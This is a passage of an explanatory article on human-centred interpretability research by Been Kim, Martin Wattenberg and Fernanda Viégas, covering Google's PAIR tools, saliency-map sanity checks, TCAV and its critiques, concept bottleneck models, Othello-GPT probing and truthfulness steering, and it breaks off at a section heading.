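# Human-centred interpretability at Google: Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and the People + AI Research initiative

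## The three researchers and the founding of PAIR, to 2019

Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas are computer scientists who worked together at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, in the second half of the 2010s. All three study interpretability, which aims to make the behaviour or inner workings of AI models understandable to people. Kim designs methods for explaining models and tests whether explanations can be trusted. Wattenberg and Viégas came from data visualisation, and in 2017 they helped found the People + AI Research initiative (PAIR), a Google team that studies how people use and understand AI systems. All three tend to start with what a particular person needs to understand about a model, then choose which of its numbers to examine.

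### Layers, gradients and two kinds of question

A neural network computes in layers. An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called the layer's activation for that input, and the last layer produces a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "horse". The numbers aren't labelled with what they represent, so an engineer can print them all and still not know why the zebra score was high.

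The gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which a score would change if that number rose slightly. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the zebra score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is about 2. Many feature attribution methods use gradients to assign each input feature a share of the responsibility for an output. When the features are pixels, the result can be drawn as a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels assigned the largest shares.

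A probe works on activations instead. To find out whether a layer carries information about stripes, a researcher collects that layer's activations for striped and plain pictures and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds on new pictures, the layer carries the information, though the network may not use it.

Researchers use these techniques for quite different purposes. Those working on mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network from its components. Kim described the split in a Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019). She said some researchers study the network as an object of science and want all the details, while those in the branch she had mostly worked in want people to understand "just enough to safely use the tool". She compared the user to someone felling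 a tree with a chain saw, who doesn't need to know how the saw works as long as the manual lists what to be careful of.

The comparison has a weakness, since someone who understood the saw had to write the manual. Kim replied, in effect, that experts in a field often know what to worry about. A doctor using a cancer classifier wants to know whether it responds to fused glands, which doctors themselves look for, or to a bluish tint unrelated to disease. Even a complete list of pixel values would not tell her, because she thinks in terms of glands and tints. TCAV, the method Kim was then promoting, tests whether a model responds to concepts like these.

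### Three careers

Kim's doctoral work at MIT, completed in 2015, was about models that are interpretable by design. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) builds on the observation that people reason by example, as experienced firefighters do when they match a new fire to typical cases they already know how to handle. The model sorts unlabelled data into clusters, and for each cluster it learns a prototype (the real item that best represents the cluster) and a short list of defining features. In a collection of recipes, it found a cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose defining ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato.

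For a defining feature, the model gives the prototype's value a prior weight of λ(1 + c) and every other value a weight of λ. With c set to 50, as in the paper's experiments on prediction accuracy, the prototype's value has 51 times the prior weight of any other value. Members of a cluster therefore mostly share the prototype's values on the defining features and vary freely on the rest.

To test whether this helped people, Kim and her co-authors asked 24 participants to assign recipes, shown only as ingredient lists, to the right cluster. Half the questions presented the clusters as prototypes, and the other half presented them as the top ingredients found by latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that describes a cluster by probabilities. Participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with the standard method. They took about equally long either way and showed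 no significant preference on the questionnaire. The sample was small, and sorting recipes is very different from medicine, but the higher accuracy without a matching preference suggests that asking users whether they like an explanation is a weak test of whether it works.

Before joining Google Brain, Kim worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and held an affiliate post at the University of Washington, according to her speaker biography for the MLconf conference. At Google she shifted her focus to existing models. She told Quanta Magazine that she did so because companies had already put such models to important uses without considering interpretability, and nobody was going to replace them all.

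Viégas studied graphic design and art history, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in data visualisation at MIT's Media Lab, and met Wattenberg at IBM, as she recounts in *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, a Google company profile from about 2020. Wattenberg, who calls himself a computer scientist and artist, writes on his website that the two led IBM's Visual Communication Lab and created Many Eyes, a public site for making and sharing visualisations. They then founded a studio, Flowing Media, before moving to Google, where they led Big Picture, a data visualisation group within Google Brain. The publications listed on Google's *Big Picture Group* page move from the spread of posts on a social network in 2013 to the insides of neural networks by 2016.

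In 2017 Wattenberg and Viégas were both senior staff research scientists on the Brain team, and they ran a group. Kim was a research scientist on the team and later a senior one. Google Research's *Been Kim* profile covers her research, tutorials and conference work and mentions no team under her. She influenced colleagues through joint papers, workshops and teaching. The *Been Kim* page in the dblp bibliography dates her earliest paper with Wattenberg and Viégas, on cleaning up noisy saliency maps, to June 2017, a month before PAIR's public launch. TCAV followed in 2018, then a search tool for pathologists and a study of the language model BERT in 2019. Outside Google, Kim co-organised a run of workshops on human interpretability from 2016 and taught a tutorial on the subject at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2017.

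### PAIR and its tools

Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) announced an initiative to "study and redesign the ways people interact with AI systems" in *PAIR*, a post on Google's blog dated 10 July. Only they are named as authors, but PAIR had a third founder, Jess Holbrook, whom Google's profile of Viégas credits alongside them. Holbrook was a researcher in user experience (UX), the study of how people experience using a product. The newsletter interview *AI as a Senior Hire, Not an Intern* describes him as the first UX researcher in Google's machine intelligence group. He has since moved to Microsoft.

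The announcement divided PAIR's work by the needs of three groups. Engineers need tools and teaching material to build and understand models; professionals such as doctors, farmers and musicians need AI that supports them in their jobs; and everyone else needs AI that does not leave them out. The first release, a pair of tools called Facets, was for engineers. Facets displays a training set before a model is trained on it. The reasoning was that machine learning requires debugging the data as well as the code.

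*Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier tool by the same people for exploring embeddings, which turn each item in a collection (a word, a song, an image) into a point in a space that often has hundreds of dimensions. The tool reduces that space to two or three dimensions and lets the user move around in it. An engineer building a music recommender can click on "Stairway to Heaven" and check that its nearest neighbours include "Whole Lotta Love" and not a song from *Frozen*. The user can also define a direction by typing two search terms. The program averages the points that match each term, and the difference between the two averages becomes an axis along which it arranges everything else. On a set of common email phrases, this revealed a surprisingly regular relation between phrases ending in a full stop and phrases ending in an exclamation mark. Much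 of the later work uses the idea that a human distinction may correspond to a direction among a model's numbers.

The What-If Tool lets users change a model's inputs and see how its output changes, without examining the model's internals. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), which Wattenberg and Viégas co-wrote, demonstrated it on US census data with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person with a capital gain of $3,411, the network gave the high-income class a score of 0.336, below the threshold of 0.5. When the user changed the capital gain to $20,000 and ran the model again, the score rose to 0.991.

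The network looks sensible so far, but the user can also look for the most similar person whom the network did class as a high earner. The tool finds this person by adding up the differences between two people feature by feature. For a number such as age, it divides the gap by that feature's standard deviation. For a category, it adds zero if the two match, and otherwise the probability that two random people in the data would share a value. The nearest high earner was slightly younger, worked longer hours, and had a capital gain of zero.

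That seems to contradict the first experiment. A third view, which plots the score as one feature varies across its whole range, explains the difference. The network had learned to treat a small gain as a sign of low income and a large gain as a sign of high income, but it did not treat a gain of zero, which 90% of the people in the data had, as a sign of low income. A simple linear model trained on the same data showed only a steady rise. No single edit would have revealed the dip in the network's score at small gains. The user learns how the model behaves, but little about what a larger capital gain would do in the world, because the edit changes one field and leaves the rest of the person's record unchanged.

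In the same view, a researcher at a large technology company noticed that the line for one feature was flat for every example. The researcher traced this to a bug that had been keeping the feature out of the live model for some time. Wexler and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool did not reach the journalists, activists and civil society groups they had hoped for. It requires a trained model and a dataset, so its audience ended up being people with some machine-learning experience.

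Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook*, published on 8 May 2019, is written guidance for UX professionals and product managers and involves no model. Its six chapters, with worksheets, follow a product's development, from working out whether users need AI to setting their expectations of a system that will change. Viégas gave Google Flights as an example of its use. The service told travellers when to buy a ticket, but they wondered why they should trust the alert. After consulting the Guidebook, the designers added a graph of how the fare had moved over the past months. Viégas told Google's interviewer that people "responded very well", which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a measurement.

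PAIR still exists, though its leadership has changed several times. Wattenberg and Viégas were co-leading it in 2021, by which time both also held chairs at Harvard, according to IEEE VIS's *Capstone Speakers*. Meredith Ringel Morris directed the team for a period, according to her Stanford biography, and VL/HCC's conference profile *Michael Terry* lists Terry as co-lead in 2024. Google Research's *Lucas Dixon* page refers to his co-leadership in the past tense. The team's website, Google PAIR's *We are Designers*, doesn't name a leader, so it is unclear who runs the team in late 2026.

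The site offers the Guidebook, interactive articles, open-source tools and research papers. Recent tools include LLM Comparator (2024), which Dixon co-wrote and which helps developers see when and why one language model's answers are better than another's. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) released *Deliberate Lab*, a platform for live group experiments that mix human participants with language models. Its code is in PAIR's public repository.

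### How to tell whether an explanation works

The papers on the Embedding Projector and the What-If Tool rely on interviews, usability sessions and stories from users, as was normal at the time. Five months before PAIR's launch, Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Kim had complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that the field mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Their paper became a common reference for how to test explanations.

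Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they do not think every system needs it. A machine that sorts letters by postal code does not, because people have studied the problem thoroughly and trust the results. Interpretability is needed when the formal statement of a problem leaves out something that matters, which they call incompleteness. An explanation gives a person the chance to notice what is missing. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which can be quantified. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. They cannot do the same for what is missing from a clinical system that optimises cholesterol levels and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Safety requirements are also incomplete, since nobody can list every situation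 in which a complex system might fail.

How good is a given explanation, then? Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a method with real users doing the real task. If a method is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. The paper also sets a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Such studies are slow and costly, but they give the strongest evidence.

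Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. In one design, a volunteer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, the volunteer says what would need to change for the model to reach a different answer, much as a user of the What-If Tool does. Kim's recipe experiment also counts as human-grounded evaluation.

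Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a measurable proxy for clarity. A researcher might take decision trees, which many people find easy to follow, and show that a new method makes them more accurate. This avoids the expense of human experiments, but a model with fewer branches or features may not be easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once somebody has checked them on humans. They wanted the field to build a large table of real tasks against methods, with measured performance in each cell, and use it to learn which proxies predict success on which tasks. They conceded that filling the table would be expensive. They also asked, more modestly, that researchers match their claims to their tests, so that a method said to help doctors is tested on doctors or on something close.

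Researchers adopted the vocabulary more readily than the expensive experiments. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, uses the three terms to organise its discussion of evaluation and reports that application-grounded tests are rare in that field. It also uses "functionally-grounded" in a somewhat different sense, to mean whether an explanation accurately reflects the model. This is separate from usefulness, because a person can find an explanation clear, and even work faster with it, when it misdescribes what the model computes.

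## From saliency maps to concepts: TCAV and its critics, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 researchers had many ways to draw a saliency map but no good way to tell whether it was right. Maps made from raw gradients also looked speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which Kim, Wattenberg and Viégas co-wrote, proposed adding random noise to many copies of an image, computing a gradient map for each and averaging the maps. Gradients can jump when pixels change by amounts too small to see, so averaging should cancel the jumps and keep the pixels that matter consistently. With about 50 copies the maps looked much cleaner, but the team had no ground truth to compare them with and judged by eye whether the highlights fell on the object.

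### Testing saliency maps

Judging saliency maps by eye turned out to be unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which Kim co-authored, proposed two tests of whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and checks whether the maps change. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network has learned no real relation between images and classes, so if its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they can't be explaining that relation.

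Plain gradients and GradCAM both passed. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, failed for the same reason.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's top layers, the signed values in its maps had almost no correlation with the originals, but the bird was still visible. This is because the multiplication reproduces parts of the image in the map even when the gradients are noise. They also found that an edge detector, which uses no model at all, produces pictures strikingly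 similar to some saliency maps.

A map that depends on the weights can pass these checks and still mislead. Kim also co-authored *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which examined methods that many users considered safer because they satisfy two axioms. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a baseline. Linearity requires that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, satisfy both. The theorems show that for reasonably rich models, including neural networks, a user of such a method may do no better than random guessing when predicting whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

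A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 5 halfway, then falls to 3 at the input, where it is still falling. Integrated Gradients assigns the feature a positive attribution, 3 − 0 = 3, although raising the feature further would lower the output. A model whose output rises steadily from 0 to 3 gets the same attribution.

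Bilodeau and colleagues cite a practical case, a clinical-trial analysis that took near-zero attributions to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs, which is roughly what the What-If Tool lets a user do by hand. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a check in the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking of features that rise and fall together can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

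Methods that examine a network's internals have similar problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper collects comparable results for probes, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into many candidate features) and methods that search for circuits. In its own demonstration, a probe detected the sentiment of film reviews even on a language model with entirely random weights.

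The proposed remedy extends the 2018 checks by running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and counting only results stronger than those the randomised versions produce. Twenty such versions are enough for a conventional significance test, so the extra computation is modest. However, a random baseline doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit a trained network equally well. The paper exempts usability studies, which examine what people understand. That exemption covers much of PAIR's work, but not a claim that a model relies on stripes.

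### How TCAV works

Even a faithful saliency map explains one image at a time, in pixels. Someone who wants to know whether ears matter to a network's "cat" score in general has to look through many maps and guess. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV and whose authors also include Viégas, let the user name a concept and get a number for a whole class. To test whether stripes matter to a network's zebra score, an analyst does the following:

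1. Collect images of the concept (striped things of any kind) and a set of random images. They need not come from the network's training data, and 30 concept images were enough in one experiment.
2. Train a linear probe on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length 1.
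3. For each zebra image x, compute S = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) is the layer's activation and h is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a zebra score. S is the rate at which the score would rise if the activation moved slightly in the striped direction.
4. Count the share of zebra images for which S is positive. That share is the TCAV score.

Take a layer with only two numbers, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra images.

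| Gradient of the zebra score | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 | 2.0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 | −0.2 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the score is 0.75. Because only the sign counts, the image with S = 2.0 adds no more to the score than the one with S = 0.8.

A score of 0.75 is uninformative on its own, because a classifier will find some boundary between almost any two small sets of pictures, including two random sets. The procedure therefore returns a vector whether or not the network represents the concept. If a random set of pictures had produced the vector (0, 1), the four values of S would be 1, −1, 2 and 1, and the score would again be 0.75. The opposite vector, (0, −1), would give 0.25. The scores for random directions average 0.5, but any one of them can be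 far from that.

Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against a different random set each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5 in a t-test. In the zebra experiments, this removed "dotted", which had scored high at one layer. The test guards against meaningless vectors, but it uses only the trained network, whereas *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a comparison with randomised networks.

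### What the first experiments found

On two widely used image classifiers, TCAV confirmed some obvious associations, such as red with fire engines. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", though neither network was trained with gender labels. These results were plausible, but saliency maps had also looked plausible, so Kim and colleagues wanted to test TCAV on a case where they knew the answer.

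To test TCAV, the team built a dataset from photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom of each. In one training set the caption always matched the picture. In the others, random words could replace some or all of the captions. The team trained four networks with different amounts of caption noise, and each could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network would stay accurate if it had been using the picture. TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, the picture's TCAV score rose with the caption noise, as did accuracy on the pictures without captions.

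Then 50 people recruited online looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The maps were made with Integrated Gradients and the team's own SmoothGrad. Participants got the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence against relying on those maps for this task, but weaker evidence for TCAV as a way to communicate, because the participants never saw TCAV scores.

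The medical test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, TCAV scores were high for signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. At level 1, the model was also sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2, a likely reason it often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1, but TCAV gave her no way to do so.

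### Concepts as controls for pathologists

The three researchers and colleagues at Google described SMILY, a search tool that pathologists can adjust, in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019). A doctor submits an image of tissue, and SMILY returns similar images from past patients along with their diagnoses. But what counts as similar depends on the case. A pathologist may care about the shape of the glands when the search has matched the inflammation around them.

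SMILY searches a 128-dimensional embedding for the query's nearest neighbours. To add concepts, the team had two pathologists mark which of 100 images showed features such as fused glands, then trained a CAV for each feature. About 20 labels were enough to produce a vector close to the one learned from all the labels. Each CAV was given a slider. Setting the fused-glands slider to +0.5 adds half the CAV to the query's position, and SMILY retrieves the images nearest the new point without any change to the network.

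Users of an early version expected the negative end of the fused-glands slider to show glands that weren't fused, but sometimes they saw no glands at all. The team fixed this by training the classifier on the opposite concept instead of on random images.

In a blind comparison, pathologists judged that moving a slider produced more of the intended concept in 99% of cases. Twelve pathologists then each used SMILY on three prostate images and a conventional search interface on three others. On seven-point scales, they rated SMILY's results more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7), the work less effortful (2.8 against 3.3) and the system more capable (6 against 4.7). Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly, but the study was too small to detect a subtle difference.

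This comes closer to real use than anything in the TCAV paper, but SMILY also let users crop the image or pick out good examples, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the sliders. Trust also rose without a measured gain in accuracy, which is good only if the system deserved more trust. But some pathologists used the tools to probe the search algorithm and work out whether a mistake was theirs or the algorithm's, which may help them judge when to trust it.

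### The objections

TCAV can test only concepts that an analyst thinks of and collects examples for, so it misses anything a network relies on that nobody suspects. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which Kim co-authored, introduced ACE, a method meant to remove this dependence on the analyst. ACE cuts images of one class into patches at three sizes, runs each patch through the network and groups patches with similar activations. After dropping outliers, it treats each group as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

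Thirty people asked to pick the odd one out of six image patches succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that humans had labelled, so ACE's groups were at least coherent. ACE also identified players' jerseys as the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball, which few analysts would have thought to test. The team inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

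ACE misses concepts that don't fit in a patch, such as the arrangement of a scene. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) reviews the field and notes that ACE's concepts are not always faithful to the model, and that a successor, ICE, did better in human experiments.

A more serious objection is that TCAV scores can reflect correlation rather than cause. There was a hint of this when the fused-glands slider sometimes returned harmless tissue with small dots that merely looked like fused glands. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019), which Kim also co-wrote, demonstrated the problem much more clearly. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. The network learned to ignore colour,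 so changing a bar from red to green did not change its prediction. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0, probably because most green bars in the data were vertical, so a direction that separates green from red also partly separates vertical from horizontal.

Their alternative measures the effect of changing the concept itself:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and "do" means setting the concept C while leaving everything else alone. For the bars, this measure is zero, as it should be. The measure is correct in principle but can be hard to apply. It's easy to recolour a bar, but much harder to turn every male doctor in a set of photographs into a woman with the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues approximated the measure by using a second network to generate such pairs of images. The quality of the approximation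 depends on that network, which they concede can absorb the same correlations, for example by adding cars when asked for bicycles.

Brown and Kvinge (2021) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that TCAV is also vulnerable to tampering with the example images that define a concept. Subtle changes to these images can make an important concept look irrelevant, or the reverse, so anyone who relies on TCAV for an audit has to secure them as well as the model.

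Scores can also vary without any tampering. In the worked example, suppose a different set of random examples had tilted the CAV from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The second image's S would go from −0.2 to 0.2, the others would stay positive, and the score would rise from 0.75 to 1.0. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples cut it to a tenth. The TCAV score often doesn't stabilise in the same way, because S keeps changing sign for images where it is close to zero. *α-TCAV* (2026) likewise warns that stable vectors don't guarantee stable scores.

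For a reliable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images into several modest sets and averaging the results, which supports the original paper's requirement for repeated runs. For a reliable vector, which steering needs, they recommend using one large set and a simpler method that subtracts the average activation of the random images from the average activation of the concept images. The Embedding Projector drew its custom axes in much the same way in 2016.

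Averaging over more runs removes only the variation caused by random sampling. It doesn't fix the problems reported in earlier work, which Wenkmann and Garreau also summarise. The CAV for one concept can change with the layer, the choice of concept images and the concept's position in the picture, and CAVs for related concepts overlap. An analyst can check for these problems by repeating the test with a second set of concept images and at several layers.

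### Building the concepts in

All these difficulties come from looking for human concepts in a network not trained to use them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, again including Kim, train the network to use such concepts from the start. One part of the model predicts a list of concepts from the image, and another predicts the answer from that list alone. For a knee x-ray, the first part estimates ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second uses those estimates to grade the arthritis.

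Because the model computes the grade only from the list, a doctor who thinks it has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can change that entry and see the new grade. The doctor in the retinopathy study could not make this kind of correction. The list also avoids the problem with the coloured bars, because the effect of an entry on the output can be measured directly.

The bottleneck models lost little or no accuracy compared with standard networks. On the x-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42, against 0.44 for a standard network. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs and the standard network 17.5%. The bottleneck models also identified the concepts much more accurately. They got 3% of the bird attributes wrong, against 9% for linear probes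 of the kind TCAV uses, trained on the standard network.

Correcting just two concepts per x-ray cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program supplied the true values from the dataset, so the result shows what doctors could achieve if their corrections were right. But in one model whose training gave little weight to the concepts, putting in the true values made the grades slightly worse, because the entry labelled "bone spur" no longer represented exactly that in the rest of the model's calculations.

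Concept bottlenecks suit fields like radiology, where doctors already grade a disease by an agreed list of signs. But someone has to label those signs in the training data, and the model needs retraining, so the method does not work for the many existing systems that TCAV was designed to examine. The list also limits the model to concepts people already have, whereas Kim later searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that were new to people.

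## Wattenberg and Viégas at Harvard: reading what a model represents, 2019 to 2026

Concept bottlenecks train a network to use human concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas studied what networks represent without such training. One early subject was BERT, a Google language model that computes 768 numbers for each word, based on the sentence around it. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, which Kim co-wrote, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) plotted 1,000 uses of the word "die" and found a separate cluster for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, position varied with the number of people who had died. When the team compressed the 768 numbers to 128, accuracy at telling word senses apart fell only from 71.3% to 71.2%. They suggested that meaning and grammar occupy separate parts of the space. But a random compression to 128 numbers still scored 69.6%, so the evidence for a special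 region for meaning is weaker than it appears from the plots.

In November 2020 Harvard announced that it had hired Wattenberg and Viégas. According to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, Wattenberg would start in autumn 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022, each as a Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science. They lead the Insight + Interaction Lab there, and both kept a post at Google. Wattenberg's 2026 profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, describes him as a part-time member of PAIR, now in Google DeepMind. The Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas* profile lists her as a Principal Scientist at Google, with a second chair at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute.

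### A board inside a language model

Researchers disagreed about whether a model trained only to predict the next word learns more than which words tend to follow which. This is hard to test in ordinary language, because nobody can write down the complete state of the world a sentence describes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote, used the board game Othello instead. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

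The team trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the model received no information about the rules, the board or the colours of the discs. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of just 0.02%.

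Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, the kind TCAV uses, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with one extra layer were wrong 1.7% of the time when applied to the network's best layer. On a network with random weights, the same probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so their success depended on what the network had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later recommended this kind of control.

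A network may carry information without using it, so the team also changed the activations, adjusting them step by step until the probe's output showed one disc flipped. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment cut the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, since it had not been trained on any game that led to such positions.

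Li and colleagues repeated the change for each square to map which squares supported a predicted move. They called the result a latent saliency map because it marks parts of the board as the network represents it, rather than parts of the input. For the network trained on random games, the maps highlighted the discs that made the move legal. A second network, trained on championship games, also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

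Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. They found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Suppose a direction in the activations gives +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc does the opposite. Over a whole game the two colours produce the same mixture of readings, so no threshold can separate them.

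In the new study, linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were right about 75% of the time, roughly what a probe would score by recognising the empty squares, about half the total, and guessing the colour of the rest. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. Adding a single vector could flip a disc, with 0.10 errors per position, so the step-by-step adjustment was unnecessary.

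This matters for methods like TCAV, which start from the user's concepts. A person looking at the board would naturally think of "black", but an analyst who tested only for that concept would have concluded that the network barely represented the discs.

Late in the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it also uses shortcuts that don't depend on the full board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, and found that all of them also came to represent the board.

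### Shifting a model towards true answers

In Othello, the researchers could check every reading against the real board, but truth is much harder to define. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023, again with Viégas and Wattenberg) defined it as avoiding common misconceptions, as measured by TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to invite false answers. The team worked with LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and with Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it that other groups had tuned to follow instructions.

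Each layer of such a model contains attention heads, units that collect information from earlier words and add it to the activation. The method has four steps:

1. Join each question to known true and false answers, run the pairs through the model and record the output of every head at the last word.
2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time on pairs held back from training.
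3. Keep the best heads (48 in the main setting). For each, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true answers. This gives a direction, θ.
4. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every word. Here σ is the usual spread of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength.

A model can avoid false answers by replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones.

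| Model | True, before | True, after | True × informative, before | True × informative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 88.6% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers gives the share of informative answers. For Vicuna, this share fell from about 93% to 84%, so the model became more truthful partly by giving uninformative answers more often. For Alpaca, it fell very little.

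Putting example questions and answers in the prompt, a simpler method, worked better than the intervention on the original LLaMA-7B. When the team used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, the intervention raised the combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%. A similar number of examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and the two methods together reached 51.4%. However, the intervention adds almost no computation and takes up no room in the prompt.

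The choice of direction mattered a good deal. In a separate comparison, steering with the difference between averages gave a combined score of 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's own direction and 31.2% for a random direction. This fits Wenkmann and Garreau's later advice to steer with differences between averages.

The direction might only separate popular misconceptions from careful answers, rather than represent truth. It isn't specific to TruthfulQA, because applying it unchanged to three other question sets raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points, but those gains are much smaller than the gain on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand what the shift does inside the model, and wrote that the method alone was far from enough to ensure truthful answers.

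### Reading a direction and pushing along it

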